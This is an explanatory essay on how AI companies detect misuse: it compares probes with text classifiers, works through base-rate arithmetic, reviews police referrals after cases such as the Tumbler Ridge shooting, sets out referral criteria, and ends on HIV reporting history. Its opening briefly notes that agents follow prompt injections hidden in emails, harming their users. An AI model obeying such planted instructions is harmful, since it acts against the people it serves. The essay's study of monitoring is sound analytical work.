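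In other transcripts, the user is the victim, because the agent follows a prompt injection that an outsider hid in an email or another source. Pramod and colleagues tested a monitor that judged the content of the whole conversation and was among the best at detecting decomposition attacks. It scored a random prompt-injection transcript above a random harmless one only 52% of the time, about the same as a coin toss. When they told it to judge the agent's actions instead, the figure rose to 98.5%. Even when the monitor flags the right transcript, a company that assumes the account holder is responsible will accuse the wrong person.

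A single Gemma model wrote nearly all of these transcripts, and Pramod and colleagues warn that the detection scores don't show the monitors are ready for real traffic. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) used more realistic data in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*. They work at Reflection AI and built a probe that detects when someone uses the company's model, Beam, for hacking. They tested it on 6,282 sessions with AI agents, about half of them from real use. An AI judge divided each session into *chunks*, such as a single request or action, and labelled each chunk harmful or harmless.

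Alfano and colleagues compared the probe with Kimi K3, a general-purpose model that read the text of each chunk and what came before it. They set both to flag at most 5% of the harmless sessions in a separate validation set. In the test, the probe detected 93.1% of the harmful chunks and Kimi K3 detected 72.7%. The comparison favours the probe somewhat, because it was trained on more than a million labels by the same AI judge, while Kimi K3 was given only a written policy.

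The probe wrongly flagged 5.44% of the harmless sessions in the main test, which were harder to tell from attacks, but only 0.56% of 3,217 ordinary coding sessions. Kimi K3 flagged 0.03% of the coding sessions, but this comparison favors Kimi K3 because it scored each session as a whole, while the probe could raise a false alarm at every word. A detector's false positive rate depends heavily on what its users do, so a company can't rely on a rate that someone else measured on different people.

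### Does a probe let a company keep less text?

The model has to compute its activations anyway to answer the user, and Anthropic's probe, which uses those activations, needs to store only one number from one word to the next. When the conversation ends, the company could keep the score and delete the text. In Anthropic's trial, the second classifier had to process only about 5.5% of the traffic.

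A probe's score of 0.97 doesn't show what the user said. If the company has deleted the conversation, it can block an answer or wait for another flag, but it can't check whether the score was right or hear a proper appeal. It could store only the conversations that the probe flags, so that reviewers could read those while most users' conversations would not be kept. OpenAI can already do this for some business customers when it needs to investigate a severe risk. But if someone spreads a plan over five chats that each look harmless, the company won't have the chats it needs to piece the plan together.

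Training a probe also requires conversation text. More than half of the conversations used to train Reflection AI's probe came from real use, and an AI judge read and labeled them. Storing activations instead of text probably wouldn't protect users much, since activations encode what the user wrote. Tetali argues in *Improving Safety with Privacy* that encryption and related techniques can limit access to conversations more reliably than company policy can, but lists appeals among the remaining difficulties. Probes can reduce how much text a company copies and its employees read, but they still screen every word from every user, so they don't address objections to the screening itself.

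### One dangerous user in a million

Suppose a service has 500 million users, and 500 of them are planning serious violence. Suppose also that its detector flags 90% of the dangerous users and 0.1% of the others. It would flag 450 dangerous users and about 500,000 harmless ones, so only about one in 1,100 flagged users would be dangerous.

In general, if π is the base rate, s is the share of dangerous users the detector catches and f is the share of harmless users it flags,

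share of flags that are right = πs / (πs + (1 − π)f)

When only one user in a million is dangerous, catching a larger share of them hardly makes the flags more accurate. A detector that caught all 500 dangerous users would still be right only about once in every 1,000 flags. For half the flags to be right, a detector could flag only about one in every 1.1 million harmless users.

If human reviewers keep 95% of the true flags and 0.1% of the false ones, about 428 dangerous users and 500 harmless ones remain flagged, so 46% of those flags are correct. Reviewing every flag at five minutes each would take about 25 people working full time for a year, which a large company could afford. But the reviewers would have read the private conversations of half a million harmless users.

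The calculation assumes that the detector and the reviewers make mistakes independently, so that reviewers are no more likely to misjudge a conversation the detector got wrong than any other. That is unrealistic, because the detector tends to flag harmless people whose conversations would worry a reviewer too, such as a novelist whose murderer plans in convincing detail, or a man who has just lost his job and writes that he wants his boss dead.

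Suppose 1% of the false flags, or 5,000, are like this, and reviewers keep half of them. They also keep 0.1% of the other 495,000. That leaves about 3,000 harmless users alongside the 428 dangerous ones, so only one in eight of the remaining flags is right. The table shows how quickly that share falls as reviewers keep more of the false flags.

| Share of false flags that reviewers keep | Harmless users remaining | Share of remaining flags that are right |
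|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 500 | 46% |
| 1% | 5,000 | 8% |
| 10% | 50,000 | 0.8% |

Checks that use different information should make fewer of the same mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues tested this on attempts to trick Claude into giving out weapons information. The scores of a probe and a text classifier were less correlated than those of two text classifiers, and the probe and text classifier together stopped more attacks. A human reviewer reads the same words as a text classifier, so they may make many of the same mistakes. A recent gun purchase or an earlier police report would be more independent evidence, but an AI company usually doesn't have it.

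In the example, each user also has only one chance to be wrongly flagged. If the detector instead wrongly flagged 0.1% of conversations, and everyone had 100 conversations with independent errors, it would flag about 9.5% of harmless users, or 48 million people. The real number would probably be lower because the same people would be wrongly flagged repeatedly. More false flags are another drawback of examining an account's whole history, unless the company raises the cut-off to compensate.

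Nobody knows how many users are planning violence. If there were 5,000 instead of 500, about one in 110 of the detector's flags would be correct before review. The 90% detection rate is also generous, because some dangerous people never mention their plans to a chatbot. A false positive rate of 0.1% is more plausible, at least for a single exchange, because Anthropic's weapons system flagged only 0.05% of queries. But that system detects dangerous content, which is easier to recognise than a person's intentions.

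### How well can anyone predict violence?

Human review helps only if people can recognise who is dangerous. In *The Accuracy of Predictions of Violence to Others*, Lidz, Mulvey and Gardner (1993) followed 357 patients at a US psychiatric emergency department whom clinicians thought might become violent, and 357 similar patients who had caused no such concern. Over the next six months, 53% of the patients who had worried the clinicians were violent, compared with 36% of the others. For female patients, the predictions were no better than chance.

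The clinicians had been worried about roughly 60% of the patients who became violent and 42% of those who didn't. If an AI company's reviewers did no better, they would keep 270 of the 450 true flags in the example and 210,000 of the 500,000 false ones. Unlike the clinicians, who had met their patients, the reviewers have only text to go on.

Structured assessments, which score people on known risk factors such as past violence, are more useful where violence is common. Fazel, Singh and colleagues (2012), in *Use of risk assessment instruments to predict violence and antisocial behaviour*, combined 73 samples of nearly 25,000 people in total. Of those rated as a moderate or high risk for violence, 41% went on to commit a violent offence. But about a quarter of everyone in the samples committed some offence during the follow-up. If only one person in a million were violent, almost all of the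 same assessments' high-risk ratings would be wrong.

Threat-assessment teams, which in a school might include the head teacher, a psychologist and a police officer, try to find out whether a particular person is preparing an attack, and then to prevent it. *The Final Report and Findings of the Safe School Initiative* (2002), by the US Secret Service and Department of Education, examined 37 school attacks. In 81% of the cases, at least one other person had known that the attacker was considering or planning something, but only 17% of the attackers had threatened their target directly. Attackers often confide in someone, and some may now confide in a chatbot. Because the study covered only attacks, it can't show how many other students said similar things and never hurt anyone.

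*Guidelines for Student Threat Assessment* (Cornell, Sheras and colleagues, 2004) covers 188 student threats in 35 Virginia schools. School teams judged 70% of them to be passing remarks, such as jokes or outbursts of anger, and the researchers knew of no student who carried out a threat to kill. This doesn't prove that the teams could tell who was dangerous, since they may have prevented some attacks, and such attacks are so rare that there might have been none anyway. The teams could also interview the student, the parents and the intended victim, which an AI company can't easily do. OpenAI does not appear to have published how often its reviewers' judgments about violence are right.

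### Hackers and propagandists leave more evidence

Groups of linked accounts give companies more evidence when they investigate cyberattacks and covert influence campaigns. OpenAI looks for "patterns of threat actor behavior rather than isolated model interactions", according to a 2025 company report quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Gives Us a Glimpse of How It Monitors for Misuse*.

In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it had banned a group of accounts promoting the International Burke Institute, a supposed expert community in Israel. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) reports that the users wrote their prompts in Russian, connected through VPNs, which hide a user's location, and told ChatGPT to remove any sign that the writer was Russian. OpenAI found the resulting comments on Substack, Telegram, X and other platforms. It also checked 36 articles on the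 institute's website and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere, some under the wrong author's name. Because these users had already acted in public, OpenAI didn't have to predict what they would do.

Several traces together can overcome a low base rate. Suppose one user in a million works for a covert campaign, and investigators find three traces in one user's activity, each 100 times as common among campaign users as among everyone else. If the traces are independent, they multiply the odds by 100 × 100 × 100, or one million, so the user is about as likely as not to belong to the campaign. Real traces often occur together in ordinary users too, as when an ordinary Russian uses a VPN, so investigators need more than three.

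People running these campaigns also use chatbots for office work. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes accounts behind fake American and Chinese immigrant personas that criticised the United States. Their users asked for code to automate logins on several social media platforms and had ChatGPT polish work reports that revealed some of the operation's security precautions. Earlier cases also help identify accounts. In *Operation “Stop News”* (2025), OpenAI linked a set of accounts to a Russian campaign it had exposed a year before.

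This kind of evidence still has gaps. OpenAI couldn't determine how some real people in Israel who seemed to represent the Burke Institute were connected to the users in Russia. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that the people behind a campaign may use several AI models and platforms, so one company sees only part of it. Searching for linked accounts can also draw in people who merely share an office network or VPN server with a suspect, and investigators may have to examine their accounts to rule them out.

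A man planning to attack his former workplace may leave none of these traces. He may have a single account in his own name and, until the day of the attack, do nothing that anyone outside the conversation could check.

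## When have AI companies reported users to the police, and by what rule?

In June 2025 OpenAI's software flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, a Canadian teenager who had described scenarios involving gun violence over several days. According to the Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Employees Raised Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect Months Ago* (2026), about a dozen employees debated what to do. Some thought she might commit real violence and urged the company's leaders to alert Canadian police. The leaders decided against it. OpenAI banned the account but concluded that it didn't meet the company's threshold at the time for referring users to police, which was a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others.

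On February 10, 2026, Van Rootselaar killed eight people and injured at least 25 in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, then apparently killed herself. OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) after learning of the shooting. When her name became public, the company discovered that she had used a second ChatGPT account, which its system for catching banned users had missed. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, disclosed this in a letter to Canada's AI minister on February 26. She added that OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account to the police if it discovered the account today. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town in April (Fortune, 2026).

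### Would a call to the police have helped?

British Columbia's premier, David Eby, said that the shooting "could have been prevented", as quoted in Global News' *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today*, but a report to the police about some violent chats might have led only to one more visit to Van Rootselaar's home. The police had already visited several times over mental-health concerns and had temporarily removed guns from the home. She had also been in contact with mental-health professionals, and none of this stopped her.

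That objection is weaker than it looks, because OpenAI presumably didn't know about the visits or the guns, and the police hadn't seen her chats. Plenty of people describe shootings to a chatbot, and it usually means little, but it is more worrying when the police have had to take guns out of the person's home. A referral would have let officers consider the chats and the guns together, and might have given them a reason to keep guns away from her for longer. It is unclear how much they could have done in June 2025, partly because the Wall Street Journal doesn't give dates for the visits or the removal of the guns.

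More explicit evidence appeared later on Discord, a messaging platform. *‘I shot them’* (Holliday, 2026) describes an FBI complaint that includes messages there between Van Rootselaar and a man she had met on a random chat site. In August 2025, two months after OpenAI's ban, she told him that she wanted to carry out the deadliest mass shooting in Canadian history, and considered a school, a mall and a Walmart as targets. In December she asked whether she would have fans afterwards. Discord reported the conversation to the authorities shortly after the attack. In October 2026 US prosecutors charged the man, a 30-year-old from Washington state, with conspiracy to murder people in a foreign country, alleging that he gave her money and helped her plan the attack.

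The Discord messages came much closer to meeting OpenAI's old threshold for reporting users to the police than anything publicly known about her ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI couldn't see the Discord messages, and after it banned the account it was worried about, it could no longer monitor that account either. It might have learned more from her second account, but O'Leary's letter doesn't describe what she wrote there.

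Hindsight can also make the decision seem worse than it was. A fair test of the threshold would include everyone whose account looked like Van Rootselaar's in June 2025, most of whom presumably never hurt anyone. If one in 1,000 such accounts belonged to a future killer, referring them all would send the police to 999 people who would not go on to kill for each one who would. The leaders' decision would look more reasonable at that rate than at one in ten. OpenAI does not appear to have published how many accounts it banned for similar conversations, so outsiders can't tell which rate is closer to the truth.

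### What changed in OpenAI's rule

*When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* (Cheon, Joo et al., 2026) compares what AI companies have published about their referrals. In August 2025, OpenAI wrote that it "may refer" a case to the police if human reviewers found an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others. Its post of April 28, 2026 is firmer and says "we notify law enforcement" when conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk. The post also makes explicit that the user doesn't have to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack. Reviewers can therefore refer someone whose conversations seem dangerous as a whole, even if no message contains a plan. Mental health and behavioural experts help them with difficult cases.

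OpenAI made this change before the public heard about it. O'Leary wrote in February 2026 that the company had begun refining its criteria with outside experts "several months ago". Global News asked when the new criteria took effect, but OpenAI didn't answer. The date matters because the company may have had the new rule for some time before the shooting. If so, it could have rechecked the accounts it had already banned for violence against that rule. O'Leary's statement that OpenAI would refer the account if it discovered it today doesn't cover people it had discovered earlier.

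Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, also noticed this gap. He asked Altman to have OpenAI re-examine every message it had flagged in the past year and reconsider whether to refer it to the RCMP, as *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (Osman, 2026) reported in March. Such a review would be intrusive because employees would have to reread many conversations that they or their colleagues had already judged harmless. It would be easier to defend if OpenAI limited it to accounts it had banned for violence.

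The new rule still requires an "imminent" risk. That is hard to reconcile with O'Leary's statement about the June 2025 account, because the shooting came more than seven months after the ban. If that account would now qualify, then either "imminent" can mean several months away, or reviewers can call a risk imminent without knowing when the attack might happen. Letting reviewers do that may be reasonable, since people planning attacks don't usually announce the date. But it means users can't tell from the rule how close to violence a conversation has to come before OpenAI calls the police.

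Cheon and colleagues worry that the flexible criteria will lead OpenAI to report people for what they might do rather than for plans their conversations reveal. This concern is serious because even clinicians who have met a person predict violence poorly. Eby concluded from the case that companies can't be trusted to choose their own thresholds, and he called for a national minimum standard for reporting. In *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, a column that also ran in the Globe and Mail, Geist (2026) argued for making the companies more open instead of having them report more users.

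### Over 200 referrals in three months

On October 30, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September. The company said these were "making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots" (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). It made a little over two referrals a day, which is very few for a service as large as ChatGPT.

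It is large, however, compared with the 28 emergency requests for data that OpenAI received in the first half of 2026, or about 14 per quarter. The periods differ, and the authorities also made hundreds of ordinary requests. But in cases of urgent danger, OpenAI now seems to initiate contact far more often than the police do, so the suspicion in most of these cases probably begins with the company's software and staff.

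OpenAI's announcement omitted most of the information needed to judge the referrals. As Rijo points out, it didn't state which countries or agencies received them, how many involved threats against particular people, how many led to arrests or charges, or whether the total had risen since earlier quarters. It would be especially useful to know how many of the 200 people the police investigated and found harmless. Without that figure, readers can't tell whether the referrals mostly prevented attacks or mostly frightened harmless people, such as novelists. It would be just as useful to know how many conversations employees read to find these cases. If they read 500 for every referral, they would have read 100,000 in three months, nearly all written by people who were never reported to the police.

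Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT's limits on weapons and past mass attacks*, reports that OpenAI will publish its first Community Safety Report in early 2027, covering July to December 2026, and plans to publish a new one every six months. According to Rijo, the company has promised anonymised examples, policy changes and "relevant data", but hasn't committed to publishing the number of referrals by country or the number of accounts it bans. OpenAI already publishes counts of its child-abuse reports, which is a precedent for regularly publishing counts of police referrals.

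### What happened to the people they reported

No conviction has been reported in any known case that began with an AI company's referral. A referral can lead to an arrest, a charge and a conviction, and each requires more evidence than the one before. An arrest shows that the police suspected someone, a charge formally accuses them, and a conviction means that a court found them guilty.

To support its claim about disrupting plots, OpenAI linked to two news reports. One is about a 36-year-old farmer in the Brazilian state of Espírito Santo, whom the authorities accused of using ChatGPT over two months to discuss plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The authorities held him for 54 days and released him on August 13 with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son.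 His lawyer denies that he is guilty. Rijo's account of the case relies on a Kyrgyz news site that cited the BBC, so some details may have been lost.

Going by those dates, his detention began about June 20. If they are right, OpenAI made this referral before the third quarter began, so the case can't be one of the 200 it was meant to illustrate.

If the farmer intended to kill his son, the referral may have saved the boy's life. If he didn't, OpenAI's report led the authorities to detain an innocent man for almost two months and separate him from his child. The order to stay away suggests the authorities still saw some danger when they released him, but it doesn't show that he would have acted. Evidence of what he did outside the chat, such as whether he had bought a weapon or told anyone else, would help settle whether he intended to do it.

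The farmer's lawyer also objects that OpenAI gave investigators only what the farmer typed, without ChatGPT's replies. If ChatGPT had been playing a character in a story, or had suggested an idea that the farmer then repeated, his messages might look much worse to a court without the replies. Sending the police as little as possible can protect a user's privacy, but a partial transcript can also hurt the user's defence.

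Rijo notes that the other link is to a local television story about cyberstalking in South Palm Beach, Florida. Cyberstalking may already be harming a victim when the company discovers it, so referring it to the police requires less prediction than referring a possible murder.

Anthropic reported a different person in Florida, a woman who wrote to Claude on September 26 and 27, 2026, that she would attack the sheriff's office with a gun. According to Cheon and colleagues, automated monitoring flagged the messages, employees reviewed them, and Anthropic notified the authorities, who arrested her on a charge of making written threats. Cheon and colleagues found no confirmation that she was indicted or tried. According to a Cybernews headline they cite, she explained that she used Claude as a diary.

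She had named both a target and a weapon, so Anthropic had a stronger reason to call the police than OpenAI seems to have had in June 2025, but it isn't clear that she was going to attack anyone. Her case also raises the question of whether laws against threats cover messages to Claude, because some apply only if the threat reached another person or if another person could see it. A threat posted on a sheriff's Facebook page would clearly qualify, but a message to Claude might reach a human only because Anthropic's software flagged it and the company's staff read it.

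These few cases are poor evidence of how referrals usually turn out. OpenAI chose the examples it linked to, and an arrest is more likely to make the news than a visit in which officers talk to someone and leave. Some of the most successful referrals may stay secret, such as when a family quietly gets help for a relative. Without the missing cases, the practice could look better or worse than it is.

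### From a private conversation to a courtroom

Cheon and colleagues use *contextual integrity*, a theory of privacy developed by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, to work out when a referral is justified. According to this theory, each setting in which people share information has its own norms about where that information may go. A patient who tells a doctor about a drinking problem expects the doctor to tell a specialist if necessary, but not the patient's employer, so only the disclosure to the employer would violate the patient's privacy.

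The theory describes any flow of information by five elements: the sender, the recipient, the person it is about, the type of information, and the *transmission principle*, meaning the condition under which it moves, such as confidentiality or consent. Changing any one of them creates a new flow that needs its own justification. Cheon and colleagues divide a referral into five stages and ask what changes at each. The Florida woman's messages went through at least the first four:

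- **Conversation.** She writes to Claude, and the company uses her words to generate a reply.
- **Detection.** Software examines the same words for signs of danger, so the purpose has changed.
- **Review.** An employee reads them and helps decide whether to tell the police.
- **Referral.** The police receive some or all of the conversation, possibly along with her account details.
- **Subsequent use.** Prosecutors and courts may use the conversation to punish her, when the company's reason for sharing it was to prevent an attack.

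Someone who judges each stage separately might approve of the call to the sheriff's office, since the people there could have been in danger, but object to jailing the woman for what she typed if the police found no gun and no plan.

Cheon and colleagues start from the principle that a company should use conversations only to answer the user, and must justify any other use. They acknowledge that this is their own moral choice, not a norm they have observed among users. This choice affects their conclusions, because someone who thinks users should expect safety checks, much as airline passengers expect bag searches, would demand less justification for detection and review. Cheon and colleagues accept those two stages as long as the company discloses how they work, so the main disagreement is about referral.

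### Eight tests for a referral

Each of their eight criteria is required, presumptive, or recommended. A referral that fails a required criterion can't be justified. One that fails a presumptive criterion can be justified only under a narrow exception the company has published beforehand. A recommended criterion adds protection, but a referral can be justified without it.

| Criterion | What it asks | Strength |
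|---|---|---|
| 1. Severity | Is there a risk of serious harm to someone's life or physical safety? | Required |
| 2. Imminence | Is the harm about to happen? | Presumptive |
| 3. Identifiable target | Is it apparent which person, place or group is at risk? | Presumptive |
| 4. Judgment | Does a human decide, based on facts in the conversation and on factors the company has published? | Required |
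| 5. Recipient | Do only risks to others go to the police, and not self-harm? | Recommended |
| 6. Minimal information | Does the company disclose what types of information it shares, and share only what is necessary? | Required |
| 7. Later use | Does the state separately control punishment for the conversation itself? | Recommended, for the state |
| 8. Notice | Does the company publish its criteria and procedures, and tell the user about the referral once the danger is over? | Publishing required, telling the user recommended |

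The strength of most criteria reflects how far three sets of American rules agree: HIPAA, the federal health privacy rules; the Stored Communications Act, which governs what email and similar providers may disclose; and California's rules for therapists. All three allow disclosure only for serious harm, so severity is required. Only California's rules call for an identifiable victim, so that criterion is presumptive. All three demand some form of imminence, which would make it a requirement too, but Cheon and colleagues deliberately weaken it because a strict rule would miss someone who had clearly prepared an attack but hadn't chosen a date.

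Three hypothetical cases illustrate the criteria. Under these criteria, the company shouldn't call the police about a user who writes "I want to kill them" in anger, without mentioning a weapon, a time or any preparation. It should call them if a user plans to attack a particular person tonight with a knife he already has. If a user has bought a gun for an attack but hasn't decided where or when, the company may refer that user under the narrow exception if an employee confirms from the surrounding conversation that the user intends to attack and realistically could.

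It is unclear whether these criteria would have led OpenAI to report Van Rootselaar. Cheon and colleagues cite her case as a reason for the exception, but the exception applies only if a conversation reveals concrete preparations. News reports mention only that she described scenarios involving gun violence. If she revealed nothing more, she would seem closer under these criteria to the person venting anger than to the one who had bought a gun. OpenAI would be more likely to report her under its own, more flexible rule, but it would probably also report more people who were never going to hurt anyone.

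The fourth criterion creates part of the difficulty by limiting the company to facts in the conversation. Van Rootselaar had posted on social media pictures of herself at a gun range, and the police knew about the guns in her home. A company that searched users' social media before deciding could make better referrals, but it would also have to investigate the lives of many harmless people. Limiting reviewers to the conversation protects those people, but it also means that reviewers will miss some users who are dangerous.

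The demand to publish the deciding factors also has a drawback, because a careful attacker who knew that mentioning a gun purchase would trigger a call to the police could avoid mentioning it. Cheon and colleagues would let companies keep their detection algorithms secret, so attackers would know less about how to avoid detection. Publication would help attackers less than it would help users who talk about violence without planning any, because those users could see that venting alone isn't enough to get them reported.

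The seventh criterion is for governments, because a company can't control how prosecutors use a conversation it has handed over. Cheon and colleagues propose that a judge review the case before anyone uses a referred conversation to punish the user for the conversation itself. They model this on a US law that restricts the use of addiction-treatment records against patients. Prosecutors could still use the conversation as evidence of another crime under the ordinary rules. The proposal would affect cases like the Florida arrest, where the charge concerns the words the user wrote.

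### What the companies have published

Cheon and colleagues compared the criteria with 27 public documents from six American companies, which they collected in October 2026. The table summarises their findings on referrals that companies make without a request.

| Company | When it may share information | Who decides | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Imminent and credible risk of harm to others | Trained staff | Police |
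| Anthropic | To prevent serious harm to a person or to property; also at its "sole discretion" | Not stated | Police, government and others |
| Microsoft | Danger of death or serious injury; crimes against the company, its employees or customers | Not stated | Police |
| Meta | Emergencies, fraud, violations of its rules and several other situations | Not stated | Police, government and others |
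| Google | To protect the rights, property or safety of Google, its users or the public | Not stated | Not stated |
| xAI | To protect rights, property or anyone's personal safety | Not stated | Not stated |

OpenAI's rule looks the narrowest, but its September 2026 privacy policy also lets the company share personal data with governments to protect its own rights or property, or if it decides that a user has broken its rules. The table follows Cheon and colleagues in letting a specific notice about referrals override a general policy. Their three evaluators, who also co-wrote the study, had first treated the general policies as decisive. On that reading, none of the six companies limits referrals to violence. OpenAI could settle the question by stating in its privacy policy that the stricter notice governs police referrals.

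The Microsoft entry is uncertain for another reason. Its most specific statements come from a company-wide page covering services such as email, and the documents don't confirm that they apply to conversations with Microsoft's chatbot, Copilot. Without that page, Microsoft's published rule would look much more like Google's.

None of the companies requires an identifiable target or specifies which facts lead to a referral. Only OpenAI has stated, in its August 2025 post, that it doesn't refer self-harm cases to the police. The other five haven't ruled out such referrals, so a person who tells a chatbot about suicidal thoughts could get a visit from the police.

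No company promises to tell users that it has reported them. There is good reason to wait while the danger lasts, since a warning could prompt someone to attack sooner or destroy evidence. But Google and Meta already promise that if an emergency delays notice of a government request, they will tell the user once the emergency has passed. They could do the same for their own referrals. As things stand, if the police look into a harmless user and drop the matter without contacting her, she may never find out that the company reported her, and so can't challenge its mistake.

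The documents may not match what the companies do. Anthropic's published rule doesn't mention human review before a referral, but its employees did review the Florida woman's messages. Anthropic could skip that review next time without breaking the rule.

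## Why did American health departments move from codes to names for HIV?

American health officials disagreed for more than twenty years about whether they needed the names of people with HIV. They wanted to contact patients, and they also needed an identifier for each person so they could tell whether two reports were about the same one.

The dispute was more about HIV, the virus, than AIDS, the illness it usually causes years later without treatment. Doctors first described AIDS in 1981, and by 1983 every state required them to report AIDS patients by name, according to *The Role of Name-Based Notification in Public Health and HIV Surveillance* (Bayer and Fairchild, 2000). Few people protested, and the leading organisation of gay doctors even asked for reporting by name, because doctors understood so little about the disease. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which later led the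 opposition to reporting HIV by name, says in *HIV Surveillance and Name Reporting* (1997) that few people objected partly because AIDS patients were mostly in medical care already and usually died quickly.

A blood test for HIV became widely available in the mid-1980s, and it identified people who felt well and might stay well for years. If their names leaked, they could lose a job, a home or health insurance. Some officials thought every argument for reporting AIDS applied to HIV too. Gay organisations and many other officials disagreed, partly because they feared that people would avoid the test. This disagreement left the states divided. By November 1999, 34 states reported HIV by name and four by code, Washington State used a mixture, and most of the others were still deciding, according to *Guidelines for National Human Immunodeficiency Virus Case Surveillance* (1999) by Fleming, Ward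 and colleagues at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency.

### Four ways to track the virus

| System | What the health department holds | Can it recognise the same person twice? | Can it reach the patient? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Name, birth date and test result | Usually | Yes |
| Name-to-code | The name for a limited time, then a code | Usually, if staff build the code carefully | Yes at first, then only through the doctor |
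| Code without a name | A code that the clinic builds | Only if the code is complete and the same each time | Only through the doctor, if the doctor can look up the code |
| Unlinked anonymous survey | Results for a group of people | No | No |

In an unlinked survey, staff typically take blood left over from another test, remove everything that identifies the patient, and test it for HIV. This is the closest of the four to aggregate monitoring. Its great advantage is that it doesn't depend on doctors remembering to send in reports. Bayer and Fairchild give the example of tuberculosis in the South African province of KwaZulu-Natal, where doctors' reports suggested that the disease had declined by 39% between 1991 and 1995, while a survey at selected sites suggested it had risen by 278%. The drawback is that nobody can tell the infected patients that they have HIV.

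Thailand at first required doctors to report both HIV and AIDS by name, but dropped the requirement for HIV after a few years and relied more on unlinked surveys. Health workers' visits had revealed to neighbours who was infected, and some people killed themselves after officials received their names. The officials had no treatment to offer at the time, so the visits did little for patients.

### How to turn a patient into a number

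Maryland and Texas both introduced a 12-digit code in 1994. It consisted of the last four digits of the patient's Social Security number, six digits for date of birth, one for race or ethnicity, and one for sex. In an example from the ACLU's *The Maryland Lesson* (1997), a Black man born on February 4, 1952, with the Social Security number 678-01-1234 has the code 123402045221.

In Maryland, the doctor who ordered the test worked out the patient's code and put it on the laboratory slip. The laboratory sent positive results to the state under that code. State officials had made codes for everyone in their AIDS registry, so they could check which reports matched someone already in it. For the others, they phoned the doctor and asked how the patient might have caught the virus, without asking for a name. This meant the doctor had to keep a record of which code belonged to which patient.

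A complete code identifies people well. Among 10,000 patients whose birthdays are spread evenly over 30 years, about 4,600 pairs would share a date of birth. If the four Social Security digits are random, adding them would leave less than one pair on average with the same ten digits. Without those four digits, the registry would have thousands of possible matches to sort out. A mistyped digit can also easily make one patient look like two. Maryland officials blamed some errors on the digits for race and sex being next to each other.

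These codes are pseudonymous rather than anonymous. An employer with workers' birth dates and Social Security numbers could calculate each worker's code and look for it in a stolen registry.

### What went wrong in Maryland and Texas

CDC's *Evaluation of HIV Case Surveillance Through the Use of Non-Name Unique Identifiers* (1998) evaluates the code systems in Maryland and Texas between July 1994 and December 1996. Only 71% of Maryland's reports and 62% of those in the Texas database had a complete code. The Texas figure overstates how complete the reports were, because officials had already set aside about 7,000 paper reports that lacked at least three parts of the code. If those are included, only about 43% of Texas reports were complete.

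The main problem was the Social Security number, which was missing from 22% of the Maryland reports and 34% of the Texas ones. Texas officials went back to 208 patients' records to fill some of the gaps, but couldn't find the number in 58% of them. Clinics knew their patients' names and had less reason to record the number.

To find out how many infections the systems missed, the researchers identified people in each state's AIDS registry who had tested positive for HIV between July 1995 and June 1996. They found a matching HIV report with a complete code for 50% of these people in Maryland and 26% in Texas. Earlier evaluations in states that used names had found that 74% to 97% of cases were reported.

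The 50% combines two failures, unreported cases and reports with incomplete codes, because a report with an incomplete code was counted as missing. About 77% of Maryland's reports from that year had complete codes, so if the gaps were random, roughly two-thirds of the cases had reached the state in some form. Some of the rest were missing because a large laboratory hadn't reported its HIV results, which could also have happened under a system that used names. When Maryland excluded that laboratory from a similar check on public testing sites, the match rate was 76.5%, according to the ACLU.

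Tracing a report back to the patient was harder. Texas didn't require doctors to keep a list linking codes to patients, and officials could match only 60% of a sample of 765 reports to a patient's record, even using the clinic's name and the test date. Maryland did require a log linking them, but only 32 of the 72 doctors and clinics that officials contacted in nine eastern counties had kept one. CDC also objected that these logs were extra lists of infected people that could leak. Maryland answered that the logs could use medical record numbers instead of names, and that patients trusted their doctors more than the government.

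### Did CDC give codes a fair trial?

Texas switched back from codes to names on January 1, 1999. Sharon Melville, a state health official, said in Relias Media's *Washington state adopts unique identifiers for reporting, tracking of HIV infection* that after three years the data had improved but were still not good enough. Maryland kept using codes, and its figures rose.

| System | Share of cases reported |
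|---|---|
| Texas codes, 1995–96 | 26% |
| Maryland codes, 1995–96 | 50% |
| Maryland codes at public testing sites, without the laboratory that failed to report | 76.5% |
| Maryland codes in a later state evaluation of public testing | 88% |
| Names, in evaluations CDC cited in 1999 | 79% to about 95% |
| CDC's minimum standard from 2000 | 85% |

The 88% comes from public testing, where the state had trained the staff. About 70% of Maryland's HIV reports came from private clinics and laboratories, so the figure for the whole state may have been lower. But some name-based systems also fell short of the 85% standard.

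In *Comments on CDC Draft "Guidelines for National HIV Case Surveillance"* (1999), the ACLU argued that the comparison was unfair because the CDC had paid states to set up name-based systems but not code-based ones. It concluded that nobody could know how well codes would have worked with the same support. Maryland asked for federal money to support its codes in 1995, 1996 and 1997, and the CDC refused each time, though it paid for the evaluation. The state estimated that $100,000 would make its HIV reporting as accurate as its AIDS reporting.

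A lack of training caused some of the trouble in Maryland. When the state trained staff at its confidential testing sites, the share of reports from those sites with complete codes rose to 96.6%. Training would have helped less in Texas, because staff can't report a Social Security number that the clinic never recorded. A code built from different details might have avoided that problem. Researchers in Los Angeles and New Jersey tried other methods, but according to Fleming and colleagues, none worked as well as names. However, *Evaluation of a non-name-based HIV reporting system in San Francisco* (2002) concluded that laboratories could feasibly report HIV without names.

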